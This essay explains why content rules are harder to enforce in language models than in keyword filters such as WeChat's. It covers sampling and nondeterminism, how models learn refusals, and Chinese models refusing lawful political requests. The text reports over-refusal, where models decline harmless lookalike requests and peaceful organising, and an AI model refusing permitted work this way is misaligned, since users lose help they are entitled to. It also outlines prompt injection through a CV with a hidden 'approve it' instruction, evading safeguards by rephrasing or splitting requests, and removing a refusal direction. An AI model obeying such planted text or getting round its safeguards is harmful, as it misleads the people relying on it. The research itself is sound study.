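# Why content rules are harder to enforce in language models than in ordinary software

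## What a content rule asks of a program

A content rule is a legal requirement that a service produce, or not produce, a specified kind of content. Governments have long applied such rules to newspapers, broadcasters and chat applications, and they now apply them to chatbots that run on language models. A country's national content regime consists of its content rules and the licences, tests and penalties that enforce them. The provider is the company that offers a model to the public as a service and is legally responsible for it.

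The law usually applies to the service. According to the Library of Congress (2023), China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not technology that isn't offered to the public. A provider therefore has to make a running product comply, and how hard that is depends on the kind of program the product uses.

### How a language model writes an answer

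A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token and choosing one. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, gives a typical model's vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In its example, the text so far is "The study found that". The model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the longer text. It stops when it picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

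A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses each token. At zero, the program always chooses the most likely token; at higher settings, it chooses less likely ones more often. Most services allow some randomness, so the same input may not produce the same output. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) warn officials who use these tools about this in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking*.

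Each probability in this loop is computed from the text so far and the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training. No step checks a list of rules. Deep learning, the method behind these models, replaces hand-written instructions with learning from data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text. An algorithm measures how improbable the model had made the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given an instruction, it may keep writing as though the instruction were the opening of a document.

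Post-training turns the base model into one that answers some requests and declines others. Developers first train it on example requests paired with good responses; OpenAI used roughly 13,000 such demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. Then people compare different answers to the same request, developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and further training makes the answers that the second model scores highly more probable. The example-based training, as Barolo explains, changes all of the model's weights, so no separate part of the model is responsible for good behaviour.

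A language model generates a refusal, an answer that declines the user's request, token by token, as it does every other answer. Post-training makes refusals likely after certain inputs. To make a model avoid a subject, a developer uses training examples to raise the probability of a refusal whenever the subject comes up, and hopes the examples cover enough of the ways users might bring it up.

A developer could instead try to remove the subject from the training data, since a model is very unlikely to write a word that never appeared there. But *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why this works badly at scale. The data often run to hundreds of terabytes, and even the developers do not know everything in them. In one experiment that the primer cites, filtering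 the data made harmful text less likely, but the models trained on the filtered data scored consistently worse on standard tests.

### The model and the service around it

ChatGPT is an application, and the GPT model is one component of it. The application adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message), filters, and a memory of past chats. Many services also add web search. The model writes a formatted request, the surrounding software runs the search and pastes the results into the model's input, and the model continues from there. The model therefore receives material that the provider did not write and may never have seen.

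A filter is a separate program that checks the user's input or the model's output and can block it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, traced where the filters sit in five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated the process five times, and decrypted the traffic between their browser and the company's server. All five services blocked some questions before the model wrote anything and cut off some answers partway through. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also stopped some exchanges after a web search had returned its results. Chinese services also check users when they open an account, commonly by sending a code to their phone, and some accept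 only mainland numbers, which are tied to identity cards.

In one exchange from that study, the model answered a question and the service withheld the answer. The researchers asked Qwen who leads China. The model wrote an ordinary reply naming Xi Jinping, and the whole reply reached the browser, but the page showed a content security warning in its place. Someone who tested only the model would have recorded a failure to refuse, even though anyone watching only the screen would have recorded a block.

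### One rule in two programs

The message filter in WeChat, China's dominant chat application, is a good example of a content rule in ordinary software. Every WeChat message passes through a company server. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) found that, for users who had registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, the server compared each message with a list of forbidden phrases and silently dropped any that matched.

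The researchers tried 26,821 keywords in group chats. The server blocked the phrase "六四纪念馆", "June 4 Memorial", which refers to the date of the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. But it delivered "Today is June fourth, I will go to the memorial", which separates the two halves of the phrase. The server also blocked messages that contained every part of certain combinations, wherever the parts appeared. One combination was "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement", so the server blocked a message from someone who wrote that their birthday was on June 4 and that they were a student reading a book about democracy movements.

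If the aim was to keep the memorial out of the conversation, the server was wrong to let the first sentence pass. It also seems to have over-blocked the birthday message, meaning that it withheld content the rule permits. Both errors are easy to diagnose, because an engineer at the company can open the list, find the entry responsible and change it. Outsiders could not see the list, but they worked out parts of it by pasting in a few hundred keywords at once. If the server blocked the batch, they kept halving it until they had isolated the entry that triggered the block. This method depends on the server treating the same message the same way each time. Some entries did change over the months of testing, apparently because the company had edited the list.

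Suppose the company adds a chatbot to the same application, and the chatbot must never discuss the memorial or the events it commemorates. The company can write the prohibition into the system prompt, post-train the model to decline, and run the old list over everything that goes in and comes out. Only the last of these works as the WeChat filter did. The old filter only had to catch what users typed, but the chatbot writes text of its own, and Ablove and colleagues point out that a model can produce forbidden content in reply to a harmless-looking question. A tourist who asks about museums in Hong Kong might get an answer that mentions the memorial. But a model that responds to the meaning of a whole message may well let the birthday through, which the list could not do.

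### The argument

The case for thinking that content rules are harder to enforce in language models than in ordinary software has five premises.

- P1: Ordinary software applies a written condition, so people can read, test and correct the rule.
- P2: A language model can answer the same request differently each time.
- P3: The model's rule is a learned tendency, with no line of code to inspect.
- P4: Users can word requests, or alter the model, so that the tendency does not act.
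- P5: Filters around the model do not fully make good the loss.
- Conclusion: No provider can guarantee that a deployed model obeys.

Ji and colleagues concluded in December 2023 that even the most advanced controls "cannot guarantee that an LLM will never produce an undesirable output". Ablove and colleagues argue that providers in China have to add filters because Chinese law is strict and post-training is unreliable. Filters suit chatbots poorly because an answer appears one token at a time, so a filter must either judge an unfinished sentence or keep the user waiting. Evidence up to December 2025 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a little more encouraging. It indicates that attacks on safeguards have become more difficult and that several layers of protection work better than one, although users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting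 it into smaller steps.

P1 establishes nothing about language models, but it describes the ordinary software they compare badly with. P2 does not imply a violation by itself, since a model could phrase its refusals in many ways and never break the rule. It matters when some of the possible answers are violations, because an ordinary user can then get one by chance. P3 does not imply failure either, since a learned tendency might hold without exception, but nobody could establish that by reading the program. P4 adds people who are trying to make the model fail. P5 answers the obvious objection that a provider need not worry if its filters catch every lapse. Someone who wants to resist the conclusion would probably do best to start by challenging P5.

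The conclusion depends mostly on the precise meanings of three words, and a reader who interprets any of them loosely will find it trivial or false.

A "guarantee" is an assurance that no violation will occur, which is much stronger than a bound on how often violations occur. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions a day on a forbidden subject and breaks the rule in one out of every 100,000 answers. The provider can truthfully promise a failure rate below one in 50,000, but the chatbot will still break the rule about ten times a day. The conclusion rules out only the guarantee, so the provider can still make the promise about rates.

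"Deployed" means in use by the public, with filters, search results and account checks in place and users free to type anything. A lapse may not count against the service if a filter catches it in time, but a forbidden passage may count even if it came from a web search. A model can also be deployed outside its developer's control. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and the copy doesn't include the filters on the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. If another company offers the copy to the public, that company is the provider, and the conclusion applies to it.

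"Obeys" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. As far as anyone could tell from outside, WeChat's server applied its list faithfully, and the sentence about going to the memorial still got through. Ordinary software obeys almost perfectly if obeying means applying the condition as written, but the WeChat filter did not obey if it means keeping a subject out of the conversation. People tend to judge language models by the second, stricter standard, because nobody can write down a subject as a list of strings. To compare the two kinds of program fairly, we have to judge both by the same standard.

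A chatbot that declines every question violates no prohibition, so obedience must also include answering what the rule permits. It must include positive duties too, such as the requirement in China's measures that services "uphold the core socialist values", which silence hardly satisfies. Obedience also depends on which act the rule prohibits. Ablove and colleagues saw answers appear on the page for a moment before the service replaced them with an error message. That would satisfy a rule against leaving such text on display but violate a rule against generating it, and "generate" is the verb in the translation of the Chinese measures that they quote.

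## Why the same question can get different answers

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, as anyone can check by asking a chatbot twice. This happens for two reasons. Most services choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The probabilities the model assigns to tokens also shift slightly with the number of people using the server, even when the provider turns the randomness off.

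### Variation by design

Before it has any probabilities, a language model computes a score for every possible next token. The program turns the scores into probabilities in three steps: it divides each score by the temperature, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the result, and divides by the total for all tokens. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the probability of token i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

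Suppose a user asks about a forbidden subject and only three tokens could plausibly open the reply. "Sorry" scores 2, "The" scores 1 and "In" scores 0. At temperature 1, raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "Sorry" is 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. At temperature 0.5, the program doubles the scores before taking the powers, which widens the gaps between the scores.

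| First token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| "The" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| "In" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At temperature 1, a third of the replies open with something other than "Sorry", and at 0.5 about 13% do. Some of these replies will still be refusals ("The subject is one I can't discuss"), but others will answer the question. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so the program skips the formula and takes the token with the highest score, which here is "Sorry" every time.

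A low temperature favours the most likely answer, whether or not the rules allow it. If "The" had the highest score and usually led to a forbidden answer, a model that often broke the rule at higher temperatures would break it every time at temperature zero.

Answers produced by random sampling can still be repeatable. The program generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same random numbers. SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, lets developers attach a seed to each request. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the same input and seed then always yield the same token, even above temperature zero. A provider that records its seeds could therefore reproduce an answer that a regulator complained about, as long as the scores also came out the same the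 second time.

Outsiders have less control over a model's settings. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, tells developers that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature they set, so outside testers can't choose temperature zero.

### Rounding and the other people on the server

The scores often don't come out the same, because computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order of addition can then change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post of September 2025 from an AI company in the United States, gives this example, in which 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros:

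- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

When the program adds 0.1 to 1e20, the result has too few digits to hold the 0.1, so rounding discards it. If 1e20 and -1e20 cancel first, the 0.1 is kept. The lab also added one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the program produced 102 different totals.

A language model computes each token's score from many long sums. Changing the order of addition usually alters only the last digits of a score, and the same token still scores highest. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can put the other one ahead, and the program then computes every later token from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how much the answers diverge. They ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, first one at a time and then on a server receiving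 six requests a second. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that difference, most pairs of answers diverged again almost at once.

Timing can affect the order of additions in some operations on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, but a model normally uses none of those operations when it computes an answer. The popular explanation for the changing order was that a GPU does many additions at once and combines the results in whatever order its cores finish. Willison (2025), a blogger who discussed the lab's post, wrote that he had believed this too. The lab tested it by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last bit.

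The lab blames server load instead. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, known as kernels, divide the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for one request, but in a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a single sum among several cores and then adds the pieces together. The split sum rounds differently from the unsplit one, which can change the user's answer.

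A server given exactly the same set of requests would produce the same answers. But users can't see or control each other's requests, so the answers look random to them, even at temperature zero or with a fixed seed.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs matched bit for bit when the hardware, software, number format and division of the model between chips stayed the same, but that changing the batch size could alter the results. *DiFR* (2025) describes another source of variation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Those parts have limited capacity, so the route one user's token takes can depend on what other users have sent.

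To measure this variation, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

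Both versions are true, and a censor would have no reason to prefer either. But load can also change the substance of an answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that a change of load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 descriptions of Feynman were identical.

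However, the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, a server using vLLM, another open-source program for running models, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Other developers took up the idea quickly. SGLang had a deterministic mode within two weeks. It was about 34% slower on average than the normal mode, and LMSYS, the group that announced it, recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM also offers such a mode, which its *Batch Invariance* documentation still describes as a beta feature that users must switch on. The developers have tested it on several DeepSeek models, among others, and vLLM supports it on some of Huawei's Ascend chips as well as on Western hardware. DeepSeek went further and used batch-invariant kernels to both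 train and run its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the overhead "minimal" and gives debugging and consistent training as the purposes.

Public chatbots may still give different answers to the same question. In January 2026 Gond and colleagues judged that deterministic inference (running a model so that the same input always gives the same output) was "largely confined to debugging and verification". They showed that one reason is the loss of speed. With eleven ordinary requests in progress, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

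Making answers repeatable now adds less computing time than it once did. LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' system, generates text quickly with the normal kernels, recomputes the recent tokens in a fixed order, and rolls back whenever the two disagree. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable answers. *CoRun* (2026) uses scheduling and padding to avoid needing batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and hold constant only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Tuned for the expected traffic, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. If those figures hold in large commercial services, providers will find it hard to argue that repeatable answers take too much computing time.

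Switching on a deterministic mode may not be enough. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two configurations each of the vLLM and SGLang modes. They varied the batch, cut prompts into pieces of different sizes, and reused stored results from earlier requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores throughout. On Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the scores from all four changed in every kind of test. This shows that batch-invariant kernels alone don't make a whole system deterministic, though users might not have noticed, since scores can change without changing any words. Qin and colleagues built an engine that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but a commercial service may also run on several types of chip with different software, which often makes exact agreement impossible.

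Not everyone wants repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues point out that creative work benefits from variety, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether.

Most services today can give different answers to the same question, mainly because their providers prefer speed and variety. A provider with control over its hardware and software could remove most of the variation.

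### Whether refusals vary too

Differences between answers matter for a content rule if they change whether the model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested for such changes in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights. The study first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised it in October 2026.

Larsen gave the models 876 unmodified harmful requests from two standard test sets, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Each model answered each request under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five seeds, for a total of 70,080 answers across all models. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the label changed at least once.

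| Model | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The figures in the last column, 18 to 28%, are high partly because they include every request for which even one answer out of 20 got a different label. Many of the changes were between refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting them as compliance instead lowered it to 17.8%.

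Some of the remaining changes come from the judge, which was itself running at temperature 1. Larsen looked at requests to which a model had given five identical answers at temperature zero, where any change of label had to be the judge's mistake. There was one such mistake in 643 requests for Llama, but nine in 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature zero are therefore not real, and the true number is probably higher, because this check can't catch errors on answers that differ slightly. Larsen also had a second model label the answers of Llama and Qwen 2.5. When only answers on which both judges agreed were counted, the share of requests with a change fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, a big drop that still leaves a lot of instability.

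More variation did not mean more violations. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that the models wrote less coherently at that setting and so gave less usable help. If so, the lower rate doesn't show that they followed the rules better.

Instability also varied by subject. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. In one analysis, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen attributes the difference to training giving clear guidance on self-harm, while it's unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text counts as harm at all. If that is right, vague content rules, such as a duty to "uphold the core socialist values", will produce less stable refusals than precise ones.

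An inspector who asks a question only once may get an atypical answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer had the same label as the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. At temperature 1, an inspector who asked each question once would therefore misjudge about one request in ten. Users can also repeat a question, and each attempt is another chance of a violation.

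It is uncertain how far these results extend to the models behind major chatbots. Larsen leaves open whether models with 70 billion weights or more behave the same way. The Feynman experiment shows that rounding still changes the wording of a model with 235 billion weights, but a larger model might make the opening of a refusal so much more probable than the alternatives that neither rounding nor a moderate temperature would often change it. Larsen's requests also came from tests of harmful behaviour that did not focus on political censorship, and the models ran without a system prompt. A filter might have caught some of the lapses, although Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese services block outputs inconsistently.

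### A perfectly repeatable model

The company with the memorial chatbot could remove all the variation by setting the temperature to zero, using one type of chip and installing an engine that passes every test of determinism. The chatbot might still refuse every time a user asks what the June 4 memorial is, yet describe the memorial in detail every time a user asks which museum in Hong Kong remembers the students of 1989.

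This chatbot is deterministic and breaks the rule for everyone who uses the second wording. With some randomness, it might have refused a few of those users. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not cover correctness, since a deterministic system can give the wrong output every time.

Determinism makes audits reproducible, but only for the exact inputs that the auditor tried. An auditor who finds a violation can reproduce it in front of the company's engineers, so nobody can dismiss it as a fluke. After a repair, the engineers can run the same inputs again to check whether that case is fixed. The inputs include the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any search results, so two people who type the same words may still get different answers.

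People often use "unpredictability" for three different properties. Nondeterminism means one input can produce different outputs. Sensitivity to wording means two inputs with the same meaning can produce different outputs, as they do in the imaginary chatbot. Unpredictability itself means nobody can tell what the output will be without running the program.

A program can be nondeterministic, hard to predict, or sensitive to small changes in its input without having the other two properties. A simulated die is nondeterministic, but anyone can predict how often it will show a six. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters, always gives the same string for the same file. But changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and the only practical way to find the new string is to compute it. For a content rule, sensitivity to wording is the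 worst of the three, because deterministic inference does not remove it and users reword their questions all the time.

Ordinary software can be nondeterministic too. Thinking Machines Lab describes a program that adds up 100 numbers on 100 cores, including each number as soon as its core finishes. The cores may finish in a different order on the next run, and rounding can then change the total. So P2 separates language models from programs like WeChat's filter, though not from all other programs, because whether a message contains a listed phrase doesn't depend on rounding or on who else is using the server.

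Deterministic inference would make a chatbot as repeatable as that filter, but its mistakes would still be harder to fix. An engineer who reproduces one has the exact question, the exact answer and several billion weights, but no list entry to correct.

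## Rules written in code and rules learned from examples

In code, the WeChat entry that blocked the birthday message amounts to one condition that drops any message containing all three parts of the entry. Anyone who reads that line can see why the message never arrived.

Each of the condition's three parts is either present or absent, so a tester can cover every case with eight messages. The server should drop only the one that contains all three parts. If the company decides that the birthday message should go through, an engineer can delete the entry or add an exception to it. Either change affects only messages that contain all three parts, so nobody has to retest the rest of the list.

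### Proving that a program follows its rule

Most programs have too many branches to test this way. For a small program where mistakes would have serious consequences, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the code does what it should. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs use the computer's memory and devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) gave a computer-checked proof that its C code always follows its specification, a precise description of what the kernel should do. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

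The seL4 project has since added further proofs, though not for every version of the kernel. Together they establish that:

- the C code behaves exactly as specified and does nothing else;
- the machine code that the processor runs matches the C code;
- a program running on the kernel can't change another program's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission;
- the system starts up in the configuration that its designers described.

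The project reports that it has found no departure from the specification in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. In that time it has found defects in parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, such as the start-up code and the support for multiple processor cores. This is the project's own account, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the proofs made a difference.

The proofs still depend on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as specified. The proof about secrets doesn't cover timing channels, which can leak information through how long an operation takes. So even the strongest assurance in ordinary software is conditional, although the developers can state the conditions.

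### Where written rules fail

*The Proof*, Trustworthy Systems' account of the 2009 work, warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". WeChat's engineers could in principle have proved that their server dropped every message containing a listed phrase, but the sentence about going to the memorial would still have got through.

Users can also evade a list on purpose. A program that looks for an exact phrase misses the same phrase with a misspelling or an extra space, unless an engineer has added that variant. Users can keep inventing new variants as the company adds old ones to the list. Most commercial software also comes with no proof that it works correctly, so the code may not do what its developers intended.

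P1 is therefore true but more limited than it seems. People can read, test and correct a rule in code only after somebody has managed to write it down, and nobody has written a specification of "discussing the memorial". WeChat's list was a crude substitute for one, but the engineers could find out exactly where it fell short, whereas a language model's developers don't know in advance where the model will go wrong.

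### How a model learns to refuse

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how three small open-weight models learned to refuse requests during post-training. They trained the models to reproduce the responses in a dataset of 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Afterwards, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest refused about 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

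The same mechanism explains both results. Training on one request changes weights that the model also uses for every other request. If x is a harmful request in the training data and x′ is some other request, then, roughly,

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

The left side is the change in the probability that the model refuses x′. K measures how similar the two requests are to the model, and it is large when the same adjustments to the weights would affect the answers to both. Post-training relies on refusals spreading to similar requests, so that 1,000 examples can teach a model to refuse requests that nobody wrote down. But the model's measure of similarity determines where refusals spread, and it may not match the legal one. Lu and colleagues found that K stayed high between harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them throughout training, so the refusal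 rates for both rose together. The smallest model's probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through training.

Details of the training examples also affect what a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divided the refusals used in training into the statement that declines and the explanation that follows. Training on the explanations alone reduced mistaken refusals and rarely made the models less safe. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) points to "inject", "drop" and "execute". These words are common in database work, but they can set off a refusal even though no engineer listed them, because they also occur in harmful requests.

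Correcting one kind of answer can therefore change others that seem unrelated, whereas a new entry about political manipulation in WeChat's list could not block a question about Python. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but keep answering factual questions about politics. They trained Qwen3-8B on refusals of manipulative requests. In the strictest version, refusals of such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but refusals also rose from 2% to 74% on a standard test of 250 safe questions that merely sound dangerous.

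The researchers could repair much of this kind of damage. They wrote pairs of similar requests, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, and included them in the training. On 1,539 new pairs, mistaken refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16% (about 443 fewer), while correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72% (about 64 fewer). Most providers would probably accept that trade-off. However, the versions of the training data weren't perfectly matched, so the pairs may not account for all of the change. Lu and colleagues had some success with another method, training the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless lookalikes before teaching it to refuse.

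Developers can therefore reduce spillover, but unlike the WeChat engineer, they can't tell from the change itself which answers it will affect. They have to retest the model on a sample of requests and hope that the sample resembles what users will ask.

### Looking for the rule inside the model

Because a condition isn't written out in any group of weights, researchers have looked at activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single pattern of activations, called a direction, controlled refusal. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

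Later studies found that refusal is more complicated than a single switch. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that many different directions could control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that one direction captured refusals of harmful requests across tasks, but that mistaken refusals varied from task to task. Removing the general direction corrected mistaken refusals only incidentally and disrupted the refusals that developers wanted to keep.

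This research rules out the strongest version of P3, that a model's refusals are completely opaque. Developers can measure how close a model is to refusing a request, and they can push it either way. But they can't tell from a direction which requests will activate it. To learn whether the memorial chatbot will refuse a new question about museums, they still have to ask it.

### Instructions and data in one channel

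The company could also state its prohibition in plain words in the system prompt, where any engineer can read and edit it. The program would use this prohibition differently from a rule in code, even though both are written down. David C explains the difference by comparing two kinds of attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

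SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. Suppose a website takes the name a visitor types into a form, pastes it into an SQL instruction and sends the result to its database. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it. This is SQL injection, and for years it was a common way to steal data from websites. Websites can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the instruction and the visitor's text separately so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. According to David C, SQL injection is now rare in websites.

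Prompt injection is the corresponding attack on a language model. In David C's example, a recruiter's software asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, but the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, which the model may follow. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as a single sequence of tokens and computes the next token from all of it. Developers can mark which part is data, or train the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions. Both measures make the attack less likely to work, but neither rules it out. David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and is wary of blocking known attack phrases, since an attacker can always reword them.

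The memorial chatbot has the same weakness, because the model receives the prohibition in its system prompt as part of the same text as the user's question and any search results. The prohibition can fail even when nobody is trying to override it. To produce training examples, López-Ávila and colleagues took about 40,000 manipulative political requests and added an instruction to refuse. A second model checked the answers and did not accept roughly one in five as a refusal. Further attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 failures. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and larger ones may follow instructions more reliably, but for them too the rule is only one part of the text that influences the answer.

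David C's main advice is to limit what a system can do if someone misleads its model. For instance, a model that reads emails from strangers shouldn't have access to sensitive tools. This is sensible when the danger is an action, such as sending money or deleting files. It helps much less with a content rule, because the rule forbids certain text and a chatbot has to be able to write text.

### When the law is vague

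Article 4 of China's 2023 measures prohibits content "harming the nation's image" and content that undermines "social stability". A programmer writing those rules into code would first have to decide what the phrases cover, and that decision would be visible in the code. Post-training spreads the decision over thousands of examples. The people who write or rate them must each judge whether, for example, a complaint about pensions harms the nation's image, and even legal experts disagree about such cases. The model then extends their judgements to new requests according to its own measure of similarity.

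Penalties can push those judgements towards refusal. Chinese regulators can fine or close a service for allowing too much. If it faces no comparable risk for blocking too much, its safest policy is to refuse anything doubtful. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, predicted that Chinese-developed models would over-block for this reason, and tested how closely the models' refusals followed the distinctions Chinese censors make.

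Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could help people organise. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote 216 political requests. Half asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or a sit-in, and half asked for help with a solitary task such as writing an essay. Half supported a government policy and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. One request for help with a sit-in about campus speech rules named Chongqing and Changsha in one version and Boston and Denver in another. Every activity was lawful and peaceful.

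The researchers gave ten models the requests in English: four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four from American companies, and two small open-weight models, one from each country. The table shows how often each group refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
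| US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the gap in the first row, because the requests were identical except for the location. Kimi, for example, provided a plan for a petition in Canada, but declined when the cities were Chinese and recommended official channels. Among the four Chinese models, Doubao refused 61.1% of the requests about foreign countries, while the other three refused between 11% and 13%.

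The Chinese-developed models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on the opinion it expressed. They refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of solitary tasks, and they refused more than half of the requests to organise in support of the government. Earlier research on censorship found a similar pattern, but the models were less selective, also refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, across all three kinds of place.

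Liu and colleagues tested whether the four Chinese models could tell criticism from organising by giving them the same requests in Chinese and asking them only to classify each one. Doubao refused to classify most of the requests about organising in China. The other three classified everything, and they correctly labelled the political requests that didn't involve organising anyone 95.2% of the time. Yet in the English experiment, these three had refused about a fifth of the requests that they later labelled as not involving organising. That refusal rate is a fairer comparison with the 95.2% than the 42% is, because the 42% includes Doubao, the strictest of the four, but it is provisional because it combines results from two languages.

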